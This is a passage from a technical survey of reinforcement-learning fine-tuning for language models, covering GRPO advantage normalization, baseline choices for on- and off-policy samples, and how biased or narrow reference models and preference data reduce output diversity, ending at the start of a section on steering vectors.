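$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Its objective, which training maximizes, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G} \sum_i \Big( \min\big(k_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(k_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta K_3(y_i) \Big)\right], \qquad k_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

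Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated the responses, and $K_3$ is the KL estimator from the previous section. Once a response's probability has risen (for a positive advantage) or fallen (for a negative one) by a fraction $\epsilon$, clipping removes the incentive to move it much further.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes how much each prompt counts. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and rewards are 0 or 1, each success in a large group gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. At $p = 0.1$ these are 3 and −0.33. Decugis and colleagues show that a prompt's weight is proportional to $p(1-p)$ without the division and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. Without the division, a prompt solved half the time counts about 25 times as much as one solved 1% of the time. With it, the ratio is about 5. Training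 raises the average solve rate $p$ without the division and the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with it.

With groups of two, dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the reward gap. The better response gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards are 1 and 0 or 0.51 and 0.50. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, conclude that the algorithm then learns from pairwise comparisons against the current policy. If rewards are noisy, this can favor the response with the lower average reward. Suppose response A always scores 0.6, while B scores 1 40% of the time and 0.5 the rest. B has the higher average reward, 0.7, but A wins 60% of their comparisons.

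Vojnovic and Yun also derive the policy at which GRPO stops changing, ignoring the clipping. Let $a(y)$ be the average advantage of response $y$ in groups sampled from that policy. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so their formula simplifies to

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - a(y)/\beta}.$$

The standard KL-regularized optimum multiplies the reference probability by an exponential instead. The difference comes from GRPO's KL estimator, which has the same gradient as the forward KL. (Vojnovic and Yun call this direction the reverse KL.) The table shows the effect for a question with two possible answers. The reference gives the better answer a probability of 10%, beta is 0.04, and each group has two responses.

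| Comparisons the better answer wins | Probability with GRPO's penalty | Probability with the standard KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 17% | 15% |
| 60% | 82% | 94% |
| 100% | 96% | Above 99.99% |

In very large groups, if each answer's reward is fixed, the better of the two answers ends up with a probability of 99.9% at this beta, whether the reward gap is 1 or 0.001. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying beta by that standard deviation, so the penalty weakens as the policy settles on one answer and its rewards vary less.

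Without the division, and with the standard KL penalty, the optimum is the usual one with beta multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, which doubles beta for groups of two. The learning rate could absorb this scale factor if there were no penalty, but with the penalty the factor changes the optimum.

### When a failed answer gets a positive advantage

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoRPO* against using the group mean as the baseline. Suppose four failed answers to a prompt score −2, −2, −2 and −1. Their mean is −1.75, so the last answer gets an advantage of +0.75, and training reinforces it although it is wrong. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the responses were failures with a positive advantage.

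Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO) puts a floor under the baseline, at the lowest reward that counts as correct:

$$b = \max(R_{\min},\, \bar r).$$

With the floor at 0, the four advantages become −2, −2, −2 and −1. Once a group's mean rises above the floor, CoRPO uses that mean as the baseline, as before, so it still scores correct answers relative to one another.

But a negative advantage does not guarantee that an answer becomes less likely. Suppose the policy gives answers scoring −2 with probability 0.7, answers scoring −1 with probability 0.2 and correct answers scoring 1 with probability 0.1. If each type has one adjustable score, as in a softmax, the group of four changes those scores as follows (before multiplying by the learning rate):

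| Baseline | Answers scoring −2 | Answers scoring −1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean, −1.75 | −0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Floor at 0 | −1.1 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

Even with the floor, the failed answer scoring −1 gains probability, because pushing down the three worse answers frees more probability than the −1 answer loses. The floor also helps the correct answer, which is not in this group. When a group does include a correct answer, the group mean helps that answer more than the floor does. If the rewards are −2, −2, −2 and 1, the correct answer's score rises by 2.25 with the group mean and by 1.5 with the floor.

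Over many groups these differences nearly cancel. A constant baseline of 0 gives the same average update as the leave-one-out baseline. The group mean gives three-quarters of that update, so it is still unbiased, up to scale, for the reward the developers wrote down. CoRPO's floored mean depends on each response's own reward, which can change the direction of the average update, but only slightly. All these methods make the −1 answer more likely on average, because its reward is above the policy's average of −1.5. Developers who don't want training to favour one kind of failure over another can give both the same reward.

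The remaining argument for CoRPO concerns training with a limited number of samples. Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a verifier that reads two candidate solutions and rates its confidence in each. The reward was 1 or 0.5 for rating the correct solution higher, and −1 or −2 otherwise. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts.

| Trained on | Tested on | Group mean | Floored baseline |
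|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the kind of problem it trained on and slightly better on the other kind. The test sets had only 196 coding and 157 mathematics problems, so each score probably has a standard error of around 3 points, although testing both methods on the same problems makes the comparison less noisy. The two coding-trained models solved 88.8% and 90.1% of the mathematics problems in at least one of 16 attempts, a difference of two problems.

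The CoRPO paper attributes the method's better transfer to learning mainly from failures. Early in training, positive advantages contributed about 0.3 times as much to the loss as negative ones under CoRPO, compared with about 1 under GRPO. The experiments updated the model only once per batch, so its responses always came from the current policy, and they used no KL penalty. The average updates under the two methods should therefore have been similar, except that the experiments discarded groups whose rewards were all equal. Such groups have no effect under GRPO, but under CoRPO a group of all wrong answers would have made each of those answers less likely.

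### Samples from an older policy

The proof fails more seriously when another policy $\mu$ generated the responses. The expected gradient $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$ is then no longer zero, but equals the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on $\mu$'s responses. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ times this gradient to the update, so the model imitates $\mu$ slightly, including its mistakes. Raising the baseline pushes the model away from all of $\mu$'s responses.

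Importance sampling restores the cancellation by multiplying each response's contribution by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. But this ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so if every token's ratio is 1.01, a 1,000-token response has a ratio of about 21,000. Developers therefore usually truncate or clip the ratios, and Han and Hu prove that adding a constant to every reward can then change the expected update. Subtracting the group mean fixes this when the algorithm uses one ratio per response, but some bias generally remains when it uses one per token. Nominally on-policy training can have the same problem, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities.

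Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the ratio and study the baseline alone. They prove that if a policy has a separate score for every response and trains on samples from a fixed $\mu$, its limit depends on the baseline $V$. When $V$ is below $\mu$'s average reward $V^\mu$, the limit is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \mu(y)\,(r(y) - V) - \tau\big)}{V^\mu - V},$$

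where $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to one. When $V$ equals $V^\mu$, only the response with the largest value of $\mu(y)(r(y) - V)$ survives, unless there is a tie. In an example, the older policy gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, a good answer 40% of the time and the best answer 10% of the time, with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. Its average reward is 0.42.

| Baseline | Wrong | Good | Best | Average reward |
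|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 35% | 51% | 14% | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0% | 76% | 24% | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 86% | 14% | 0.83 |
| 0.42 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

A very low baseline leaves the policy close to the old one, while a high baseline eliminates the best answer because the old policy rarely gave it. If each round's policy generates the samples for the next round, a baseline of 0 multiplies the odds of the best answer over the good one by 1.25 each round. A baseline of 0.42 eliminates the best answer in the first round. In this example, a baseline of about 0.29 is already high enough to eliminate it, so a baseline just below the average can still be too high to keep the best answer.

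For language models, Arnal and colleagues write the baseline as $\bar r + \delta V$ and recommend lowering it by setting $\delta V$ to about −0.1. Later papers write the shift differently. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, make the same adjustment by subtracting a positive $\delta$ from the mean. Decugis and colleagues write the baseline as $p + \delta_A$ and warn that it lowers the probability of successful responses on prompts the model nearly always solves. That happens only if $\delta_A$ is positive, whereas Arnal and colleagues recommend a negative shift.

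In their experiments, Arnal and colleagues used rewards of 1 and −1 and replaced the policy that generates the samples only every 250 training steps. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems seven times with the group mean as the baseline and seven times with the baseline set 0.1 below the mean. All seven runs with the unshifted mean collapsed, while the lower baseline made training more stable. Accuracy generally improved as the baseline approached the mean from below, then collapsed once it reached the mean.

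*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, a 2026 paper that proposes a different remedy, independently compares Asymmetric REINFORCE with GRPO. When training used older samples, Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics tests and GRPO averaged 46.4%. GRPO did better on three of the tests (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025), by between 1 and 5 points, and worse on the other four. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* also treats successes and failures differently on old data, but through the importance ratios.

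### The baseline that keeps the optimum in place

With a KL penalty, old samples need not move the model away from the optimum. Cao and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward, which gives $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. At the optimal policy, this penalized reward equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ for every response, a value they call the optimal soft value.

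In the previous section's example with two correct answers and beta at 0.1, the soft value is 0.77. The common correct answer has a reward of 1, but the policy makes it ten times as likely as the reference does, so its penalty is 0.23 and its reward minus the penalty is 0.77. The wrong answer has a reward of 0, but the policy makes it so much less likely than the reference does that its penalty is −0.77, and subtracting that penalty also gives 0.77.

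The group mean then also equals the soft value, whatever the source of the responses, so the policy stays at its optimum. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of updates, the policy can stay at the optimum only if the baseline equals the soft value there or the algorithm uses full importance ratios. Without a KL penalty, only the ratios make this possible. This is consistent with the collapses that Arnal and colleagues saw with the plain mean, since they used neither a KL penalty nor these ratios.

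The result does not cover how well training reaches the optimum. It also assumes that each action leads to a predictable next state, which is true of text generation but not of an agent whose tools return random results.

Cao and colleagues' bound on the loss from limited data requires the data to cover the responses of every policy the model could learn. Lowering the baseline relaxes this requirement. The extra imitation keeps the model near responses in the data, and they prove that, under certain conditions, this imitation is equivalent to optimizing against the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. This principle, known as pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, gives a guarantee relative to any single policy that the data covers well.

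Pessimism moves the point where training settles slightly away from the optimum, so the shift should shrink as data accumulates. In their theorem, the shift is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. With eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts, the formula gives a shift of about 0.004, far below the 0.1 that Arnal and colleagues used. The theorem is about rates and its constants may be loose, but it gives little support for using the same shift at every scale.

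### Whether to raise or lower the baseline

Garg and colleagues recommend raising the baseline, while Arnal and colleagues recommend lowering it. These recommendations conflict when all eight answers to a prompt fail and receive a reward of −1. Garg and colleagues' baseline, which cannot fall below 0, gives each answer an advantage of −1. Arnal and colleagues' baseline, set 0.1 below the mean reward, gives each an advantage of +0.1.

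The age of the samples explains much of the disagreement. When a model trains on its own fresh responses, a wrong answer is sampled less often as it becomes less likely, so training lowers its probability less often. In a batch from an older policy, the wrong answer keeps appearing at its old rate, and each appearance lowers its probability further, even after the current model has stopped giving it. Putting too much weight on failures is therefore more dangerous with old samples.

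Decugis and colleagues find that the balance between successes and failures matters, although the proof implies that with fresh samples it should not matter on average. They trained models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on programming and software engineering, with rewards of 0 or 1, and in some runs divided all negative advantages by a number $\delta$. Entropy collapsed when $\delta$ was above 1, which gives successes more weight, and rose when $\delta$ was below 1, which gives failures more weight. Setting $\delta$ too low could block learning.

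Their explanation involves tokens the model never samples. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million and every advantage is −1. Each sample without the token raises its score by a millionth, and the rare sample that contains it lowers its score by almost 1. These effects cancel on average, as the proof requires, but a training run that never samples the token gets only the increases. The increases would be negligible under plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each parameter's steps, so even a tiny gradient can produce full-sized steps if it is steady.

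Decugis and colleagues advise starting with equal weight on successes and failures, and adding weight to failures only if entropy collapses. They used a $\delta$ of 0.3 or 0.5 in their 7-billion-parameter runs and 0.8 in their 32-billion-parameter run. Their method, FADE, adjusts $\delta$ automatically from the current entropy and also changes the weight on hard prompts as the model improves. It did better than the best fixed settings on a set of competitive programming problems at every number of attempts.

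Dividing negative advantages by $\delta$ is intended to isolate the balance between successes and failures, but it also multiplies a prompt's average update by $(1-p) + p/\delta$. With $\delta$ at 0.5, this factor is 1.9 for a prompt the model solves 90% of the time and 1.1 for one it solves 10% of the time. Some of the effect could therefore come from the extra weight on easy prompts.

For fresh samples, this evidence favours a baseline near the mean, raised only when outputs become too uniform. For old samples without a KL penalty or full importance ratios, it favours a baseline below the mean. Many large training systems use samples that are a few updates old, which puts them between these cases. Training with several baseline shifts at each of several sample ages would show the age at which a baseline below the mean becomes the better choice.

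## What happens when the reference model is biased or has lost diversity?

The KL-penalized optimum keeps the reference's odds between equally good responses, so a narrow or biased reference leads to a narrow or biased policy. But a policy can also be narrow for reasons other than the reference. Preference data may favour typical text, and some training objectives make a common good answer even more common.

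Suppose the reference model is twice as likely to produce one of two equally funny jokes as the other. Training with an unbiased reward and an ordinary KL penalty keeps the odds at 2 to 1. If the reward favours familiar text, training can raise the odds to 64 to 1 with the same reference model.

### How the reference becomes narrow

The usual reference is an SFT model, which has often already lost diversity. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models a target distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and asked for one draw at a time. They compared 200 draws with the target using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. A model that always answered A would have a distance of 0.30.

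In OLMo-2, which has public checkpoints from every stage of training, the average error over five targets rose from 0.236 after pretraining to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. More training does not always increase the error. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions of extra tokens had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned one. Pretrained models are still imperfect samplers. All three that Jang and colleagues compared with their instruction-tuned versions missed both five-option targets by more than 0.20.

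*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in the diversity of poems. Semantic diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity between the responses' embeddings, was 45.4% for the pretrained Llama model underlying Tülu 3 70B, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore occurred during SFT, which produced the model that DPO used as its reference.

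Fine-tuning can also restore variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure the probability that two independent responses to a prompt are the same, and divide the model's figure by the target population's:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(\pi_{\text{model}})}{C(\pi_{\text{target}})}.$$

If people split evenly between two answers and the model gives one of them 90% of the time, the collision ratio $R$ is 0.82 divided by 0.5, or 1.64. The model is too narrow when $R$ is above 1 and too varied when it is below 1.

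They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four came close to 1 with enough data. They also fine-tuned the models on human solutions to programming problems, measuring the similarity of program structures instead of counting exact matches. The ratios for these problems started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1.

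Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{target}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{model}})}$. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes this divergence, so a flexible enough model with enough data must be about as varied as its target. The diversity losses in OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 are consistent with this result if their fine-tuning data was less varied than pretraining text, or too limited to convey its full range. A developer who wants a broad reference therefore needs fine-tuning examples that show the desired range of answers. The collision ratio alone is not enough to check the model, because a model that reverses a 90–10 split among people also has a ratio of 1.

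### When raters prefer typical text

Preference data can narrow the policy even when the reference is broad. Zhang and colleagues argue that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They treat the learned reward as the response's true quality plus a bonus for typicality, using the reference's log-probability as the measure of how typical a response is:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

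Any further term that depends only on the prompt cancels. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{[r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

When two responses are equally good, training therefore raises the reference model's odds between them to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6, so odds of 2 to 1 become 64 to 1.

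Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more typical response got the higher helpfulness rating. They computed log-probabilities with two pretrained models that had no instruction tuning. A Bradley-Terry regression gave an $\alpha$ of 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. The estimate involves no policy training, so it reflects the preference data and not the reference model or training objective.

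In four other preference datasets, a pretrained model assigned a higher probability to the preferred response 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because the pairs did not have matched correctness ratings, so the preferred responses may have been more likely because they were better answers.

The regression used the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole response. For 100-token responses, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. With beta at 0.1, the exponent is 1.06, and odds of 2 to 1 become about 2.1 to 1. With beta at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the exponent is 6.7, and the same odds become about 100 to 1. The measured bias is therefore large enough to cause severe collapse in long responses only when beta is very small.

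The derivation also assumes that the model that defines typical text is the same as the reference. If raters favour text that is typical of the pretrained model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and the reference is an SFT model, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A broader reference changes only the first factor. In the example with an exponent of 6, a reference that made the two jokes equally likely would still leave odds of 32 to 1. Correcting the reward would do more. For example, MARA overwrites the rewards of all responses above a threshold, which also removes the typicality bonus among them.

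### Asking for a distribution instead of one answer

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of a single joke, and then samples from the list. The researchers reason that even if a collapsed model always gives its most likely response, the most likely response to this request contains several different jokes.

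On creative writing, this prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much semantic diversity as direct prompting. On poems, Tülu 3 after DPO retained 66.8% of the pretrained model's diversity with this prompt, compared with 23.8% with direct prompting.

Much of the gain may come from asking for several answers at once. Human raters scored how different pairs of jokes were on a four-point scale. Jokes from direct prompting scored 1.83, those from a plain request for a list scored 2.93, and those from a request for a list with probabilities scored 3.01. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for a list with probabilities does about as well as asking for all possible answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, asking for all possible answers reached 92.8%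 coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original version of the probability prompt.

Jang and colleagues give a reason to expect some benefit from asking for a distribution. On 100 public opinion questions, they had GPT-4o answer as 100 different people, one call at a time, and compared the pooled answers with real survey results. The total variation error was 0.46. A single request for the distribution of answers cut it to 0.22. Some knowledge of the range of human answers therefore survives in a model that hardly ever varies its own. (Their tests with stated targets show less, because the model could describe those distributions by repeating the prompt.)

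These prompts leave the weights unchanged, so the model would be just as narrow if it became the reference for another round of training. The prompts are more useful for choosing what goes into the next dataset. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions each, added worked answers from another model, and fine-tuned three smaller models on the results. Average accuracy was 32.8% before fine-tuning, 30.6% after fine-tuning on questions from direct prompting, and 36.1% after fine-tuning on questions from the basic version of their prompt.

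### The same KL penalty on two tasks

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a broad reference can protect variety. Its benchmark consists of problems with several correct solutions and a program that identifies which solution a response uses. The solutions to a problem are different valid plans in PantryPlan, a planning task with ingredients, and different sequences of steps to the same answer in MathIR, an algebra task.

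The benchmark measures accuracy and variety separately. Accuracy is pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight responses is correct. For variety, let $q_c$ be the share of correct responses that use solution $c$. Pairwise correct-mode diversity is then

$$\mathrm{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2,$$

the chance that two correct responses use different solutions. It is 0.18 when two solutions have shares of 90% and 10%, and 0.5 when they are equally common. Counting the distinct correct solutions among eight responses would mix the two properties, since a model that is right more often has more chances to show a second solution.

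In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B using a variant of GRPO and a KL penalty towards the starting model, with penalty weights (beta) from 0.001 to 0.3. The table compares training at the largest beta with their method, which replays past solutions.

| Task | PCMD, KL penalty | Pass@8, KL penalty | PCMD, replay | Pass@8, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | 0.931 | 0.825 | 0.557 | 0.797 |
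| MathIR | 0.099 | 0.207 | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, the model's diversity was 0.91 before training, and the penalty preserved it almost exactly, as the formula for the optimum predicts. Matched runs without the penalty ended with a diversity of 0.000. On MathIR, the penalty kept slightly more diversity than replay did, but the model solved far fewer problems than it did with replay.

The comparison between PantryPlan and MathIR does not isolate the effect of the reference's diversity, because the task changes too. Low accuracy in the reference could alone produce the MathIR result. With rewards of 0 and 1 and beta at 0.3, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/0.3}$, or about 28. If the reference solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the optimal policy would solve it 2.7% of the time, which gives a pass@8 of about 0.20. A reference that rarely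 finds a solution can therefore be a poor anchor, even if its few correct answers are varied.

Replay makes training less dependent on the reference. The first time the model finds a new solution to a training problem, the algorithm stores that response, up to a limit of 16 per problem. If $\mathcal{B}_x$ is the set of stored responses, the method adds the loss

$$L_{\text{replay}}(x) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}_x|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{B}_x} \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}.$$

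This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful solutions. Each distinct solution gets equal weight, however many times the model found it, and stays in training even after the policy stops producing it.

Averaged over five tasks, replay raised pass@8 by 0.337 and PCMD by 0.294 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and by 0.279 and 0.134 for Qwen2.5-3B. When d'Aliberti and colleagues weighted the stored solutions by how often the model found them, rather than equally, the model produced 0.32 fewer additional solutions per problem in eight responses, with similar accuracy.

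Replay can preserve only solutions the model has already found, whereas a KL penalty can protect solutions it has not yet sampled. This may be why the penalty did better on PantryPlan, where the starting model already used many solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a different base algorithm, adding replay made almost no difference on PantryPlan, though that comparison had one run per method.

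### When the objective sharpens the reference

In self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher. Only the teacher's prompt includes a correct solution, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) show that this objective can favour common answers even at its exact optimum.

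They analyse a fixed teacher and add a KL penalty towards the starting model $\pi_0$, which is also the reference. If $d$ is a correct demonstration drawn at random, the optimal student is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{s(y)/(1+\beta)}, \qquad s(y) = \mathbb{E}_d\big[\log \pi_0(y \mid x, d)\big] - \log \pi_0(y \mid x).$$

The score $s(y)$ replaces the reward. It is large when a demonstration makes response $y$ more likely, and it can differ between two equally correct responses.

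Suppose the starting model gives the common correct answer nine times as often as the rare one, and 90% of the demonstrations show the common answer. If a demonstration multiplies the odds of its own answer over the other by 4, the optimum multiplies the original odds by $4^{0.8/(1+\beta)}$. The odds rise from 9:1 to about 27:1 without a penalty ($\beta = 0$), and to about 16:1 with $\beta = 1$. They would stay at 9:1 under the ordinary RL objective, or if each answer appeared in half the demonstrations. This suggests that balancing the demonstrations, as replay balances its stored solutions, could prevent the increase.

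In a simulation with 100 actions, two separate groups of which were rewarded, GRPO kept both groups at every positive beta, while self-distillation collapsed onto one group at every beta. This collapse is more extreme than the formula implies, probably because the simulated teacher changes with the student, so each update starts from odds that earlier updates have sharpened.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs in which several routes were valid but some were shorter. The self-distilled model did well with one attempt but gained little from more, and it produced the fewest distinct routes. It solved none of the graphs in which some routes were blocked. On four sets of science questions, self-distillation was more accurate than GRPO on a single attempt, but its success rate again levelled off sooner with repeated attempts. Both methods used the same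 starting model and included a KL penalty, so these experiments nearly isolate the effect of the objective.

### Preference collapse

A reference can also be biased towards one opinion. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that when people disagree, a model should give each response in proportion to its support, and that a KL penalty prevents this even if the reward model is perfect.

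When beta is 1, the optimal policy's odds between two responses equal the reference's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose 80% of people prefer response B, but the reference gives response A 99 times as often as B. The optimal policy's odds for A are 99 divided by 4, so it gives A about 96% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case where the reference is so one-sided that people's preferences make almost no difference.

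Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with the entropy bonus of the reference-free objective, which removes the reference from the optimum. To keep the model from producing gibberish, they apply the bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference exceeds a threshold, and use the KL penalty for the rest. The reference then helps determine which responses count as plausible text, but doesn't affect the relative probabilities of those that pass.

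They measured success as the KL divergence between the model's and the reward model's choice probabilities for two responses. With beta at 1, the remedy lowered this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But this measure closely matches what the remedy optimizes. For Llama-2-7B with beta at 0.1, the setting with the lowest divergence also made responses almost twice as long and hardly changed their entropy (0.90, compared with 0.92 under the KL penalty).

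The experiments also provide little evidence about whether minority opinions disappear. The reference model usually gave one of two sampled responses nearly all of their combined probability. Xiao and colleagues suggest that differences in length may explain this. Two long responses can have very different probabilities even if they express the same opinion. A better test would add up the probabilities of all responses that express each opinion.

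Matching raters' preferences is also the wrong goal for some questions. If 80% of raters recognize the correct answer to a factual question, a model that matches them gives a wrong answer 20% of the time.

### Bias inherited by the reward model

Xiao and colleagues assumed a perfect reward model to isolate the effect of the reference. Real reward models usually start from a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model and may keep some of its biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

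Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The log-probabilities of the underlying language models showed the same difference before and after instruction tuning.

To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. When they varied the dataset size, about 100,000 pairs largely removed the gap. That number may not apply to other models. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs, and a pair of Llama and Gemma reward models from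 outside the study still had a large gap after more than 630,000. The training method for that pair was designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its bias.

A bias shared by the reward model and the reference would affect the policy twice. If the reward includes $\alpha$ times the log-probability from a shared base model, the optimum has the same form as with typicality bias, even if the raters had no preference for typical text. The results from Christian and colleagues show that replacing the reference may leave part of the bias in the reward. But they measured the ranks of single words, so their results do not give a value for $\alpha$ or show how much of the bias would reach a trained policy.

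### How to test the reference alone

No published experiment appears to change only the reference's diversity or bias while keeping the data, starting point and optimizer fixed. Liu and colleagues replaced only the reference in DPO, but their references also differed in size and quality, and they measured win rates. Christian and colleagues varied the model used to initialize the reward model. Skobelev and colleagues compared two starting distributions on synthetic languages, but model size and the language changed too.

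The simulation in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) would need only a small change. In it, a small network chooses among 200 actions, 12 of which are correct for each type of input. The network first learns to give the correct actions a combined probability of about 10%, split less evenly for some inputs than others. The most likely correct action gets roughly a third of that 10% in the most even cases and three-quarters in the most skewed. Training then starts from this network, with a frozen copy as the reference. Rewards and penalties are computed exactly, so there is no sampling noise.

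The missing experiment would train the same starting network against two references. Both would give the correct actions a total probability of 10%, but one would spread it evenly over the 12 correct actions and the other would be as uneven as the most skewed case. At the optimum, the policy should have a PCMD of 0.92 with the even reference and about 0.44 with the skewed one. A smaller difference after training would mean the starting point or the update rule still influenced the result. Repeating the test at several betas and training lengths would show when the reference begins to dominate.

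With language models, experimenters could make the two references by fine-tuning copies of one SFT model on correct solutions to the same problems. One copy would see many different solutions to each problem, while the other would see a single solution repeated. The experimenters would have to check that both copies were equally accurate before using them.

To check one of their measures, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B to favour ten words associated with authority. One could train the original Gemma twice with the same reward, using the original as the reference in one run and the altered copy in the other. Comparing the two results would show how much of a known bias the KL penalty passes from the reference to the trained model.

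## What does a steering vector take from its contrast sets?

Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations while the model generates text. The vector's baseline is a set of texts, and the vector contains every average difference between those texts and the ones that show the desired property.

### Building the vector

The researcher first chooses a layer and a token position. Most methods use the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to. If $h(x)$ is the activation there for text $x$, the vector is the difference between the averages of the two contrast sets:

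$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j h(x_j^-).$$

During generation, $h + c\,v$ replaces $h$ at that layer, where $c$ is the steering strength. A negative $c$ pushes the model away from the property.

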